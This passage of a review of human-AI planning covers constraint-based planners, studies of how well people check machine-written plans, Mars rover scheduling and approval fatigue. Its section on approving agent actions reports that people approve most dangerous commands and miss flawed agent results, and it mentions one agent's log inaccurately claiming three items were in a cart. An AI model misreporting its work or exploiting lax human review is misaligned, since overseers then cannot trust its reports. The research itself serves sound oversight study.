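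This proof doesn't settle which patient should go, and refueling may be another option. Suppose a fuel depot lies 1 unit from the hospital and the ambulance's tank holds 10 units. If the crew refuel first, they return to the hospital with 9 units and can make both trips, but each patient waits an extra hour. If they fetch one patient first, they return with an empty tank and can't reach the depot. A planner can find both plans once somebody has added the depot to the model, and a doctor can estimate how dangerous the wait is. But somebody still has to make a value judgment about how much danger to one patient is acceptable for the sake of the other.

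### Working around a missing concept

Correcting the bridge was easy because the model already had a predicate for open roads. Now suppose the bridge is open, but a nurse knows that patient 2's oxygen will run out before a second trip. The ambulance model doesn't represent oxygen, and an expert would have to add it. The nurse can instead say "patient 2 first", which refers only to places already in the model. In PDDL3 this is `(sometime-before (at patient1 H) (at patient2 H))`. The same formula was a mistranslation when the dispatcher wanted patient 1 first.

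Singh, Miller and Reid (2021), in *Collaborative Human-Agent Planning for Resilience*, tested whether people can find such workarounds. In their setup, the planner has a base model $\Pi$, but the plan has to succeed in a fuller model $\Pi'$ that the planner can't use. A person may change the initial state $I$ and the objective $O$, so the planner solves $(\Pi, I', O')$. For example, deleting `(open bridge)` changes $I$, and "patient 2 first" changes $O$. Singh and colleagues did not let people change action definitions, because they expected operators under time pressure to make mistakes in doing so.

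Singh and colleagues asked 24 participants, from backgrounds such as defense science and government, to direct drones that had to photograph ships, visit sites and deliver supplies. In each of six tasks, participants saw a planner's plan on a map and then received an "intelligence update" about something the planner's model left out, such as fog. They worked out a better plan by hand and wrote down in English what they would tell the planner. The researchers translated these statements into PDDL3 preferences, which are conditions that a plan should satisfy but may break, and ran the planner again.

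They scored the plans with a separate model that included the uncertainties. A plan earned 20 points for each goal or preference it achieved and 10 for each pair in the right order, and lost 1 for each action. Where the update gave no probability, they assumed 50%. The last column of this table shows how much of the gap between the original plan and the best possible one the participants' constraints closed:

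| What the update reported | Original plan | With participants' constraints | Best possible | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog over part of the area | 72 | 80.9 | 83 | 81% |
| One friendly ship, one hostile ship with missiles | 65 | 70.7 | 87 | 26% |
| A strong headwind for one drone | 76 | 85.8 | 92 | 61% |
| One drone out of service, one friendly ship | 63 | 67.3 | 68 | 86% |
| Two drones low on fuel | 53 | 58.7 | 70 | 34% |
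| Uncertainty about where the supplies are | 70 | 76.9 | 80 | 69% |

The constraints raised the expected score by 10.2% on average. Nine of the 144 responses did not improve the plan, and one of those made it worse because the participant had misunderstood the update.

The planner made the original plans without the update, so the 10% doesn't show that people plan better than a planner with a corrected model. If the missing fact can be expressed in the model, as the flooded bridge can, correcting the model is better than working around it. The participants also had an easier job than a responder in a flood, because the update told them what was missing.

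Singh and colleagues counted 112 responses that described a property the plan should have and left the steps to the planner, and 32 that dictated steps, such as sending a drone to a particular place. Leaving the steps open helped in the fog task. Many participants' own plans took the photo three cells from the drone's next stop. Their constraints only ruled out taking it in the fog, so the planner could use a spot one cell away. With the hostile ship, the participants' own plans did better, scoring 73.8 against 70.7, because the constraints didn't control the drones as intended. Singh and colleagues believe that the participants would have corrected these constraints if they had seen the resulting plans.

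Constraints can also slow the planner down. The average planning time rose from 0.57 seconds to 55 seconds, almost entirely because of the headwind task. In that task, a participant who assigned one ship to each drone got a plan in about a second, while one who wanted the same drone to photograph both ships waited three minutes. A dispatcher cannot know in advance which wording will be slow.

### Telling the planner how to search

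People may also be able to help when the model is correct but the search is hard. In *Collaborative Planning with Encoding of Users' High-level Strategies*, Kim, Banks and Shah (2017) asked 36 people, mostly students, to solve two planning problems each and describe their strategies. They routed aircraft to carry passengers in one problem and assigned satellites to observations in the other. Their strategies included using a particular plane as much as possible and having all the passengers meet in one city.

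Two experimenters turned 53 of the 72 strategies into PDDL3 preferences, taking about three minutes for each. The rest, such as advice to "pass by any bottlenecks", were too vague. Fifteen of the 53 needed a variable that the domain model didn't have, such as the number of times a satellite had calibrated its instruments. So even advice about strategy sometimes requires an expert to change the model.

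Kim and colleagues report that the strategies lowered the cost of the planner's plans by 12.6% on average. That figure matches the average for the four conditions whose problems involved numbers or time, where the reductions ranged from 9.8% to 15.9%. The average across all six conditions is about 8%, because the strategies made no significant difference to the two simpler problems. In one of those, the planner had already found an optimal plan, so the strategies could not lower the cost. They raised it by 2.5% on average, though four of the ten strategies kept the plan optimal.

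The participants' own plans had lower costs than the planner's in five of the six conditions. In the aircraft problem with numbers, the planner's plan cost 18,210, plans made with the participants' strategies averaged 15,840, and the plans the participants had already made themselves averaged 7,869. The strategies closed less than a quarter of the gap between the planner's plan and the participants' own.

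This kind of help may matter less now, because the planners dated from 2011 and 2012, and LLMs can now write heuristics that give a planner similar hints about a domain. But knowledge about the flood remains useful however good the planner is, because searching the model more thoroughly won't reveal that the bridge is under water.

### When constraints make things worse

Kim and colleagues used preferences because a poor strategy, encoded as a hard constraint, could leave the problem without a solution. With preferences, the planner looks for the plan $\pi$ with the lowest total of

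$$\sum_{i} c(a_i) + \sum_{p \,:\, \pi \not\models p} \lambda(p)$$

where $c(a_i)$ is the cost of each action and $\lambda(p)$ is the penalty for each preference $p$ that the plan breaks.

These penalties can contain value judgments. Suppose the bridge is closed, and the dispatcher makes each patient's arrival a preference, so the planner minimizes fuel plus penalties. If the penalty is 10 for leaving patient 1 behind and 6 for leaving patient 2, the total is 4 + 6 = 10 for fetching patient 1, 4 + 10 = 14 for fetching patient 2, and 16 for staying at the hospital. The planner sends the ambulance for patient 1. If both penalties are 3, the total is 7 for fetching one patient and 6 for staying, so the optimal plan leaves both patients at the clinic to save fuel.

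Kim and colleagues set each strategy's penalty at 20% of the problem's estimated cost and found that values from 1% to 50% made little difference. They think this is because almost all the strategies were helpful, so the result is weak evidence about penalties that weigh one patient against another.

The flood shouldn't be encoded as a preference, because a planner might accept the penalty and send the ambulance into the river. Physical facts belong in the model or in hard constraints, and preferences should express only wishes that people would give up for a good enough reason.

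Hard constraints can also outlast the reason for them. Suppose the nurse's "patient 2 first" is in the file when the bridge closes. The clinic then finds another oxygen cylinder, and the dispatcher decides to fetch only patient 1. But the old constraint still requires patient 2 to arrive before patient 1. That takes two trips and 8 units of fuel, so the planner reports that no plan exists, although the ambulance could fetch patient 1. Recording the reason for each constraint would help. The system could also rerun the planner with one constraint removed at a time, which would identify the problem if a single constraint is to blame.

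### Letting users set how strict a rule is

*VeriPlan* (Lee, Porfirio and colleagues, 2025) lets users decide how strict each rule in a plan should be. GPT-4 drafts a plan from an ordinary request and extracts the rules it should follow. The user confirms or corrects each rule in English, much as in the MIT translation framework, and then sets its strictness with a slider. A model checker, a program that examines every state of a formal model, checks whether the plan breaks any rules. GPT-4 gets up to three attempts to satisfy the rules, after which the user can change them and try again.

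Lee and colleagues explain the system with an example in which a family counselor has to escort three relatives from a waiting room to a counseling room. Hospital safety rules allow the counselor to escort only one person at a time, and relative B can't be alone with A or C. The counselor starts with every rule at 100%, but GPT-4's first attempts fail. The counselor then lowers one rule to 50%, thinking it might be possible to escort A and C together.

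But this puzzle has a solution that follows every rule. The counselor takes B across, returns, takes A across, brings B back, takes C across, returns, and finally takes B across. So the counselor loosened a safety rule because GPT-4 failed to find a plan, though nobody had shown that the rules conflicted. A complete planner would have found this plan. In the case of the ambulance and the flooded bridge, it would have proved that no plan could meet every requirement. Before people relax a safety rule, it is worth checking whether the requirements actually conflict.

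The sliders can also let a plan through without checking it against every rule. VeriPlan tests a plan against a sample of the rules, and rules with lower settings are less likely to be sampled. If a rule at 50% has an even chance of selection, the checker skips it half the time, and the user then gets no warning if the plan breaks it.

Lee and colleagues tested VeriPlan with 12 people, who each did two of three planning tasks: the counseling problem, cooking a dinner and scheduling a week. Participants rated the full system higher than GPT-4 alone for performance, usefulness and satisfaction, but not for ease of use. These ratings are opinions, and Lee and colleagues didn't report how many plans were correct.

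Being able to review and correct rules seems to have mattered more than the sliders that set how strict each rule was. Without the review step, five participants gave up after at most two attempts because the system had misunderstood their rules and they couldn't fix them. Removing the sliders significantly lowered only the rating for usefulness. Seven participants found the sliders particularly useful for flexible tasks such as scheduling, but four couldn't tell what a given percentage did. Six also raised the strictness of rules that GPT-4 kept breaking to get it to follow them, so a setting of 100% didn't always mean that a rule was important to the user. Ten of the 12 participants wanted the system to suggest changes when a plan failed, such as which rule to relax.

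### Asking what is still possible

To make good suggestions, a system has to determine what each rule excludes. PlanPilot, the program behind the chat tool by Horn and Gnad, can do this for all plans up to a chosen length. It uses *facets*, actions that occur in some valid plans but not all. With the bridge open and a limit of eight actions, the ambulance problem has two plans, one for each order of the patients. Both begin with a drive to the clinic, so that drive isn't a facet. "Load patient 1 in step 2" is a facet because it occurs in only one plan. If the dispatcher enforces or forbids it, one plan remains.

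PlanPilot can show that an action is a facet by finding just one plan that contains it and one that doesn't. It can therefore answer many questions without listing every plan, which helps because even small problems can have an enormous number of plans.

PlanPilot's commands are hard to learn, so Horn and Gnad added an LLM, GPT-5.4, and named the result PlanCopilot. The LLM only turns questions into PlanPilot commands and explains the answers. Its instructions contain a fixed procedure for each common type of question. To apply a user's constraint, the LLM lists the facets, forbids every one that breaks the constraint, and requests a remaining plan. If no plan remains, it tells the user.

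As Horn and Gnad word this recipe, it would miss an action that occurs in every plan, because such an action isn't a facet. In the flood case, with 4 units of fuel, both ambulance plans use the bridge for all four drives. If the dispatcher typed "don't use the bridge", there would be no facet to forbid, and PlanPilot would return a plan that still uses it. GPT-5.4 might detect the problem, but the recipe would be safer if it also checked the actions that every plan shares.

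Ten volunteers tested PlanPilot and PlanCopilot on a Blocksworld problem with five blocks. None had used PlanPilot before, and only one had heard of automated planning. The 12 tasks included comparing two plans, counting the plans that remained, and forbidding two stacking moves. With PlanCopilot, everyone solved all 12 tasks, in 16 minutes on average. With PlanPilot alone, they solved 9.5 on average and took 45 minutes. Half the participants started with each tool, and all ten were faster with PlanCopilot. The failures with PlanPilot came from syntax errors and crashes.

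The LLM still made a few mistakes. It once reported a number that didn't match PlanPilot's output. When a user asked for the facet that would leave the most plans, it sometimes chose another one. When one participant switched to German, it confused no longer enforcing an action with forbidding it. In the ambulance problem, a dispatcher who no longer insists on taking patient 1 first has two plans to choose from, but if the LLM forbids taking patient 1 first, only the plan that takes patient 2 first remains. The participants recovered from such mistakes by asking follow-up questions.

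The study didn't test an LLM without PlanPilot, a comparison Horn and Gnad call the most important addition for a longer paper. So it shows that a chat interface makes PlanPilot much easier to use, but not how much PlanPilot improves the answers. A frontier LLM might do well by itself on a problem with five blocks. A larger problem would be a better test, because counting the remaining plans, or showing that none remain, requires reasoning about the whole set of plans.

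### Editing the plan directly

People can also change the plan. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents AMBIPOM, a prototype built to study how users do this. AMBIPOM has an LLM draw up a plan for several LLM agents and displays it as a graph of steps, with arrows showing which results each step needs. A user can comment on the whole plan or on selected steps, and the LLM rewrites the plan or those steps in response. The user can also add, delete and reconnect steps by hand, or have the LLM merge or split them.

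Thirteen people at an industry research lab each tried to repair eight faulty plans, such as one for calculating the average number of chapters in the Harry Potter books. They used the full version of the tool for four plans and a basic version, which allowed only comments on the whole plan and simple edits by hand, for the other four. They reached the right answer in 71.2% of tasks (37 of 52) with the basic version and 63.5% (33 of 52) with the full one. The difference is too small to show that the extra options did harm, but there is no sign that they improved the results. Participants found changing the graph less tiring with the full version.

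People using AMBIPOM usually combined several kinds of edit, typically having the LLM rewrite a large part of the plan and then repairing details by hand. One participant compared asking for a complete rewrite to "rolling a dice", because the LLM might spoil parts that already worked. Of 178 written comments, 169 told the LLM what to do, such as splitting a step, and only nine described what was wrong. In the drone study, most people described what they wanted and left the steps to the planner. The tasks were very different, but AMBIPOM's display of individual steps may also have encouraged people to give instructions about them.

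He and colleagues also tested how well an LLM carries out such edits. They damaged 200 correct plans to create 1,150 faulty ones and gave the LLM comments on how to repair them. Comments on selected steps left the rest of the plan unchanged, as intended, but often led to worse repairs than comments on the whole plan. On the math problems, 84.0% of the plans gave the right answer after a comment on the whole plan, compared with 54.5% after a comment on selected steps. The second figure rose to 65.7% when the LLM could also see the rest of the plan. The gap was largest when a step was missing, at 86.0% against 12.8%.

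A local change can easily break something elsewhere in the plan. Suppose the bridge is open, and a dispatcher selects only the ambulance's second trip and asks the LLM to use the ridge road. The new trip looks reasonable by itself, but it needs 4 units and only 2 remain after the first trip. An LLM that is given only the second trip's four steps may not detect the shortfall, but VAL would reject the plan at step 7.

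## How well do people check plans written by machines?

A dispatcher reading that plan would have to add up the fuel for all four drives to notice the shortfall. Several experiments have measured how often people notice faults in machine-written plans.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, asked 30 people to judge plans for a robot that carries balls between rooms. Each person judged eight plans, two in each of four sessions, and earned a bonus for accepting correct plans and rejecting wrong ones. In one session, the plans came from Fast Downward and were always correct. In the other three they came from GPT-4o, and half were wrong.

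| Session | What participants had seen when they decided | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Fast Downward | The plan | 88% |
| GPT-4o | The plan | 76% |
| GPT-4o with explanation | The plan, a verdict on it and the reason | 88% |
| GPT-4o with revision | The plan and a partly rewritten version | 69% |

Every Fast Downward plan was correct, so accepting them all would have scored 100%. People misjudged 12% of the plans in that session, always by rejecting a good one. The gap between Fast Downward and plain GPT-4o was not statistically significant.

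The explanations improved people's judgments significantly. However, the researchers wrote them by hand, and each one stated whether the plan was correct. One said the plan was wrong because the robot never moved a certain ball to its room. In the plain GPT-4o session, participants had to decide before they learned the verdict. The result therefore shows that people mostly follow a correct verdict, though even with the explanations they misjudged 12% of the plans. An LLM that explained its own plan could get the verdict wrong and still give a convincing reason.

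Participants also rated their trust in each planner from 1 to 7. The rating for Fast Downward rose from 5.68 to 6.27 after participants learned that its plans were correct, while GPT-4o's stayed just below 4. Explanations made no significant difference to trust, which is reasonable, since half of them were reports that the plan was wrong.

In the revision session, participants picked one of two lines in the plan, and GPT-4o rewrote everything from that point. Final trust was higher than with plain GPT-4o (4.45 compared with 3.85) and the share of correct judgments was lower, but neither difference was significant. Chen and colleagues suspect that people assume a revised plan has been corrected, even though the same model wrote both versions.

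### Trusting a plausible plan

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested 248 people on six everyday tasks, such as exchanging currency, setting alarms and planning a trip. GPT-3.5 wrote a plan for each task and then carried it out in a simulation. Three of the plans were correct and three were faulty. One group could only watch, a second could edit the plans, a third could correct each step during execution, and a fourth could do both.

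Before execution, participants said whether they trusted the plan to give a correct outcome. Those who couldn't edit the plans trusted about 87% of the correct ones and about 87% of the faulty ones. This makes $t$ and $f$ equal in the formula for checkers, so a plan that these people trusted was no more likely to be correct than any other.

Some of that trust was more reasonable than the scoring suggests. The plan for paying off a credit card counted as faulty, but GPT-3.5 still got the right result in 78% of the fully automatic runs. Trust was harder to justify in the currency task. The user wanted two transactions and the plan put both into one step, but the program could carry out only one action per step, so every automatic run failed. A tutorial had explained the one-action limit, yet 80% to 89% of the participants who couldn't edit the plan trusted it. The fault was easier to see once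 the plan had run. In the group that only watched, 11% distrusted the plan, but 48% distrusted the result.

Editing helped a little with the currency plan, raising the success rate from zero to between 10% and 13%. But people also edited the three correct plans and, on average, made each of them worse. In the alarm task, 95% of runs succeeded when nobody intervened, compared with 75% when people edited the plan and then left the execution to GPT-3.5. Correcting steps during execution worked better, mainly in the trip task, where GPT-3.5 usually chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Corrections raised the success rate in that task from 6% to 23%.

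Over all six tasks, the success rate was 54% when people were not involved and 56% when they were involved at both stages, which is not a significant difference. People who took part in the planning reported more mental effort and frustration, and they were less confident in the plans.

GPT-3.5 is long out of date. A current model would make fewer mistakes, so trusting every plan would do less harm. But its plans would look at least as plausible, and its remaining mistakes would probably be harder to find.

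### Planning with a suggestion

People may be more critical of a suggested plan if they have to hand in a plan of their own. Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) tested this in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, using an early version of PlanBench. In a first study, 39 of 50 people solved a small Blocksworld problem unaided. A second study compared 23 people who worked alone with 22 who first saw a plan from InstructGPT, an early LLM. Seventeen of those who worked alone (74%) and 18 of those who saw the suggestion (82%) produced a valid plan, a difference of about two people. The suggestion made no significant difference to time or mental effort.

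InstructGPT solved only about 7% of such problems by itself, so probably no more than one or two of the 22 suggestions were valid. Four people believed theirs was correct, and two submitted it as their own plan. Valmeekam and colleagues see this as a possible sign of *automation bias*, the tendency to go along with an automated recommendation instead of examining the evidence. The evidence for it is weak, because the other 18 didn't believe the suggestion. But most of InstructGPT's plans were bad, and Blocksworld problems with up to five blocks are easy to work through. A dispatcher given a long plan by a frontier model would have much less reason to doubt it.

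### Do people and AI do better together?

Research on other tasks gives a broader picture. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 106 experiments that measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. They expressed each difference as Hedges' $g$, which is roughly

$$g \approx \frac{\bar{x}_{together} - \bar{x}_{alone}}{s}$$

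where $\bar{x}$ is an average score and $s$ is the standard deviation of the scores. People with AI did better than people alone ($g = 0.64$) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone ($g = -0.23$).

When people were better than the AI at a task, the combination beat both ($g = 0.46$), but when the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's alone ($g = -0.54$). One research group found both patterns with the same experimental design. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In classifying photographs of birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are worse at a task are also worse at knowing when to overrule the AI.

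Most of those AI systems were older than today's LLMs. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI with 420 papers, nearly all new. People with AI again did better than people alone ($g = 0.53$) but worse than whichever of the two, people or AI, did better alone ($g = -0.35$). The second result rests on only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons. AI agents did the searching and data extraction, and the researchers checked just 30 papers at each stage, so the exact figures may change. The second comparison is also slightly unfair to the combination, because chance helps decide which of two measured scores is higher.

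These averages suggest that a dispatcher shouldn't recheck fuel arithmetic that VAL has already checked. They are less informative about a dispatcher who knows that the bridge is flooded. In most of the decision tasks from 2024, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and then the person made the final choice. *AutoAnalysis* found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task, though Vaccaro and colleagues warn that other features of those experiments could explain the difference.

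### How often people just approve

Many AI agents ask a person for permission before they act. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of requests to carry out a single action. Most of these actions are harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence. Partway through a coding session, each tester was asked to approve a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more permission requests. Anthropic used these results to justify replacing most requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also had less reason to be careful because they were working in a test environment rather than on their own projects.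 Real users may refuse more often, but their refusal rate would have to be far higher before anyone could rely on them to catch such commands.

Smaller studies have had similar results. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three of 16 participants said they read permission requests carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to make the requests go away. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports about agents that work with users' files and found that weak review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request didn't make clear what the command would do.

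People seem to check whole plans more carefully than single actions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) suggests this may be because a typical request for a single action shows one line of raw code, while a plan gives the reviewer much more information. But Anthropic doesn't report how many of the rejected plans were faulty. Users may have changed their minds about what they wanted, or they may have rejected good plans, as some of Chen's participants did.

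People can approve fewer steps without paying less attention. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes an earlier Anthropic study in which experienced users let the agent work alone for longer but interrupted it more often when something looked unusual.

### Why people miss errors

Many errors are small compared with the plan around them. If the ambulance takes the ridge on its first drive, the plan differs from the correct one by a single word. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 employees of a technology company use Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and lists its plan and actions. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium, and ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In another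 task, a participant believed a log entry that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart, but the cart held only two.

In a later study by the same group, people who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. A summary of the process can hide a mistake in one step, while a full list of steps is too long to read. The longest plan that LAMA produced in the frontier comparison had 1,438 steps, which would take a dispatcher two hours to read at five seconds per step.

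Few people have two hours to check a plan during a flood. Software developers interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they clicked through familiar requests and sometimes skipped the review when they were short of time. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls it *approval fatigue* when people have to approve so much that they stop paying close attention.

People may also lose the skills they need for checking. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) connect this to Lisanne Bainbridge's old observation that once a machine does the routine work, the person who is supposed to step in when it fails gets less of the experience needed to do so. One of the 12 AI users they interviewed said their coding skills were "getting rusty". That is one person's impression, and measuring such a loss would take a much longer study.

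People who review a good planner's work also see few errors to learn from. Suppose one plan in 100 is faulty and a dispatcher reviews 20 a day, so that a faulty plan comes up every five days on average. If the dispatcher catches 13.6% of them, as Anthropic's testers did, they will stop a faulty plan about once every five weeks and approve all the other plans, just as they would have without reading them.

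### Showing people what the checker found

The best-supported remedy is to make failures visible. Dissanayake and colleagues had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent. Participants readily identified defects that made an automated test fail, but when defective code passed the tests, they often missed the defects and were often still highly confident. Some ran only general checks that could not have exposed the defect, and some found evidence of it but misread it.

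A failed precondition reported by the plan validator VAL would be a visible failure of this kind, and the hand-written verdicts in the robot study worked in much the same way. None of these experiments used a plan validator, but together they give fairly good reason to show people a validator's results.

Plans that pass a validity check can be dangerous, because a dispatcher who reads "plan valid" may feel less need to ask whether the bridge road is open. Showing what the result depends on would be safer, for example "valid if the bridge road is open and the tank holds 4 units". Nobody has yet shown that this wording makes people check the road.

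Where an automated checker works well, a person who reviews the same thing may add very little. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%). Of the 116 it let through, the testers refused only six. Using both would have stopped 89.6% of the commands, barely more than the automated check alone. The experiment planted only dangerous commands, so it can't show how many safe ones the automated check would have blocked.

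### Asking specific questions

Another idea is to replace "Approve this plan?" with narrower questions. The final interface that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built comes close to this by listing the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions for the user to go through one by one. Twelve people found errors faster with it than with the standard display ($g = -0.65$ for time), but their accuracy hardly changed ($g = 0.18$). When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right ($g = 0.85$). A neat list of assumptions may therefore reassure people as much as it informs them, though these estimates are rough because there were so few participants.

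A list of assumptions like this helps only if the reviewer can tell which one is false. VAL can check whether the route uses 4 units of fuel, and the dispatcher can call the crew to find out whether the bridge is open now. The crew's answer doesn't depend on how convincing the plan looks.

Asking people to think before they see the machine's answer may also help. Researchers call such measures *cognitive forcing*, and a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found that they can reduce overreliance on AI. A dispatcher might have to write down which patient should go first and which road is safe before the plan appears. This takes time, so it is better suited to a few important decisions than to every trip.

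### Planting known errors

An organization can also occasionally add a faulty plan to the review queue to test whether the reviewer notices. Anthropic's experiment shows that this works as a measurement and can be done safely. The researchers changed only the text on the screen, so the dangerous command could never run. A planted ambulance plan would likewise have to be impossible to send to a crew.

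It is much less clear that planted errors make people better at finding real ones. Each tester saw only one planted error, so the experiment couldn't measure improvement. One person interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues recalled that an invented citation "snapped me out of it" and prompted more careful checking, but the researchers don't know whether this effect lasts beyond the immediate failure.

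Planting errors in plans to measure how many a person catches is slow. If a dispatcher catches 16 of 20 planted errors, the observed detection rate is 80%, but with so few trials the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%. If one plan in 50 contains a planted error and the dispatcher checks 20 plans a day, even those 20 trials would take 50 days. The planted errors also have to resemble real ones, because a dispatcher who reliably notices two patients assigned to a one-patient ambulance may still approve a route over a flooded bridge.

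## What have trials in space, military and emergency planning shown?

Most of the people in the laboratory studies had little to lose if they approved a bad plan. NASA has shared planning with machines for more than 20 years, with spacecraft at stake, and the US Air Force compared planning tools with military staff in 2025. These trials include fewer controlled comparisons than the laboratory studies, but the people in them worked under deadlines and with incomplete information.

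### MAPGEN: sharing a day's planning on Mars

In January 2004, NASA landed two rovers, Spirit and Opportunity, on Mars. Each needed a new plan for every sol, or Martian day, which is about 40 minutes longer than a day on Earth. The team on Earth had 19.5 hours to study the latest data, choose the next sol's work, plan it and turn the plan into commands.

The mission encouraged scientists to ask for more observations than the rover could make, so that no time or energy would go unused. A person called the *tactical activity planner* then had to fit in as many observations as possible without breaking the flight rules for operating the rover safely. On earlier missions, people had done this by hand and used software mainly to simulate the plan and find broken rules. The rover team also had MAPGEN, a program that could build and repair plans. Bresina, Jónsson and colleagues describe how the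 planners used it and what they disliked in *Mixed-Initiative Planning in MAPGEN*.

MAPGEN did not search through states one action at a time. It treated the start and end of every activity as variables and connected them with constraints. Most timing constraints had the form

$$l_{ij} \leq t_j - t_i \leq u_{ij}$$

where $t_i$ and $t_j$ are the times of two events, and $l_{ij}$ and $u_{ij}$ are the shortest and longest gaps allowed between them. A standard algorithm can quickly tell whether a set of such constraints has a solution, and it can find the earliest and latest possible time for every event.

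Suppose the rover has to take two images of the sky between 10:00 and 15:00, with the second at least 30 minutes after the first. The first can start at any time from 10:00 to 14:30, and the second from 10:30 to 15:00. If the plan has them at 10:00 and 11:00 and the user drags the first to 12:00, MAPGEN moves the second to 12:30, the permitted time closest to 11:00. The user can't drag the first image past 14:30.

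Some rules don't fit this form. The rover could not move its arm while driving, for example, so MAPGEN had to choose which came first. If the user then dragged one activity towards the other, the dragged activity pushed the other along and their order stayed the same. To swap them, the user needed a special move that ignored MAPGEN's chosen order until the activity was in its new place.

Users could decide how much of the planning to hand over to the program. "Plan all" left everything to it. "Plan selected goals" added a few chosen observations to the existing plan, and "place selected goals" tried to put one activity near a time the user had picked.

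Users rarely chose "Plan all", even though its plans contained nearly as many observations as possible. The tactical activity planner had to defend the plan at an approval meeting, where scientists and mission specialists criticized it, and a plan built entirely by the program was hard to explain. Such plans also tended not to reflect preferences that nobody had entered in the model. Users more often added a few observations at a time. The final plan was similar, but they understood it, and they had a complete plan ready at almost any point if time ran short.

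Like TRIPS, the evacuation planner from Rochester, MAPGEN changed the existing plan as little as possible after each request and gave up completeness to answer quickly. If finding a place for an observation took more effort than its priority justified, MAPGEN left it out, even though a longer search might have found one.

### What the people at the meeting could see

MAPGEN always enforced the timing rules, while people judged things that its model didn't contain. Scientists could require three images to be taken between 30 minutes and six hours apart, but couldn't ask for the widest possible spacing. They could also require a reading between 10:00 and 15:00, but couldn't ask for it to be as close to noon as possible. Only people could judge which observation would be the least serious loss, or whether a plan would be difficult to turn into commands. The people at the approval meeting therefore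 added information, unlike a dispatcher who repeats VAL's fuel calculation.

Bresina and colleagues considered the need for better explanations their clearest lesson. When MAPGEN couldn't fit an activity in, it could list a minimal set of conflicting constraints. During planning, this list could contain hundreds of constraints, so only the program's developers used it. Bresina and colleagues later found ways to shorten such lists about tenfold, but a list of 300 would still leave someone in a hurry with about 30 items to read. With the bridge closed, the ambulance dispatcher would need only one sentence saying that two trips over the ridge take 8 units of fuel and the tank holds 4.

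Users also wanted to work temporarily with plans that broke a rule, which is useful when a person needs to move three activities and the plan is valid only after the last move. MAPGEN allowed only valid plans throughout. Its developers designed a way to switch rules off and on, but never got to build it. Users also wanted to know things such as what they would have to drop to let the rover drive further.

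The main evidence that MAPGEN helped is that NASA kept using it. *Mixed-Initiative Planning in Space Mission Operations* (Bresina 2007) reports that the mission still planned with it after more than two years and that its lessons influenced the planning system for the next rover. Bresina and colleagues don't compare it with planning by hand, so we can't tell how many extra observations it made possible. It is more informative that people preferred to build the plan with it piece by piece, even though it could plan the whole day almost optimally.

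### A scheduler on board the rover

The Perseverance rover, which landed in February 2021, now does part of this work on Mars. For more than two years, people on Earth fixed the times of its activities in advance. On 5 October 2023, a program called On Board Planner took over its schedule, as Chien, Francis and Gaines (2026) explain in *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars*. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which operates the rover, include MAPGEN in the history of this approach in their slides on the mission's planning system.

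People still choose the rover's activities, and On Board Planner schedules them. A fixed schedule has to leave spare time after each activity in case it runs over. If the team allows 60 minutes for a task that takes 40, the rover waits for 20 minutes. On Board Planner can use those 20 minutes for the next task if the rover has enough energy.

On Board Planner is a search-based system, so it is closer to the symbolic planners than to an LLM. *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2026) reports that by December 2025 it had handled over 400 plans covering more than 700 sols, and that it revised the schedule 16 times a day on average. Nobody on Earth could approve each revision, because a signal takes about 20 minutes to reach the rover. JPL therefore had to check the planner before relying on its plans. Chien describes analysis, prototyping and testing, followed by a gradual introduction.

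Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet boosted rover's* (2026) reports a gain in scientific productivity of more than 10%. If this figure compares the mission before and after the system was introduced, different terrain or different scientific work could explain part of the gain. Even so, the system's 700 sols of daily use provide far more evidence than any LLM planner has from Mars.

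### Two drives with a route from Claude

Before a drive, people at JPL normally study images of the terrain and mark waypoints for the rover, usually no more than 100 meters apart. On 8 and 10 December 2025, Perseverance followed routes that mostly came from Claude, an LLM that can also interpret images. It drove 210 meters on the first day and 246 on the second, according to JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026). The process, which Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* describes in more detail, went roughly like this:

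1. JPL engineers gave Claude data and lessons from their years of driving the rover.
2. Claude examined images from orbit and data on slopes, looking for hazards such as boulder fields and sand ripples.
3. It joined ten-meter segments into a route, criticized and revised its own waypoints, and wrote the commands in the rover's programming language.
4. Engineers ran the commands through a simulation of the rover that covered over 500,000 variables.
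5. They reviewed the route, made small changes and sent it to Mars.

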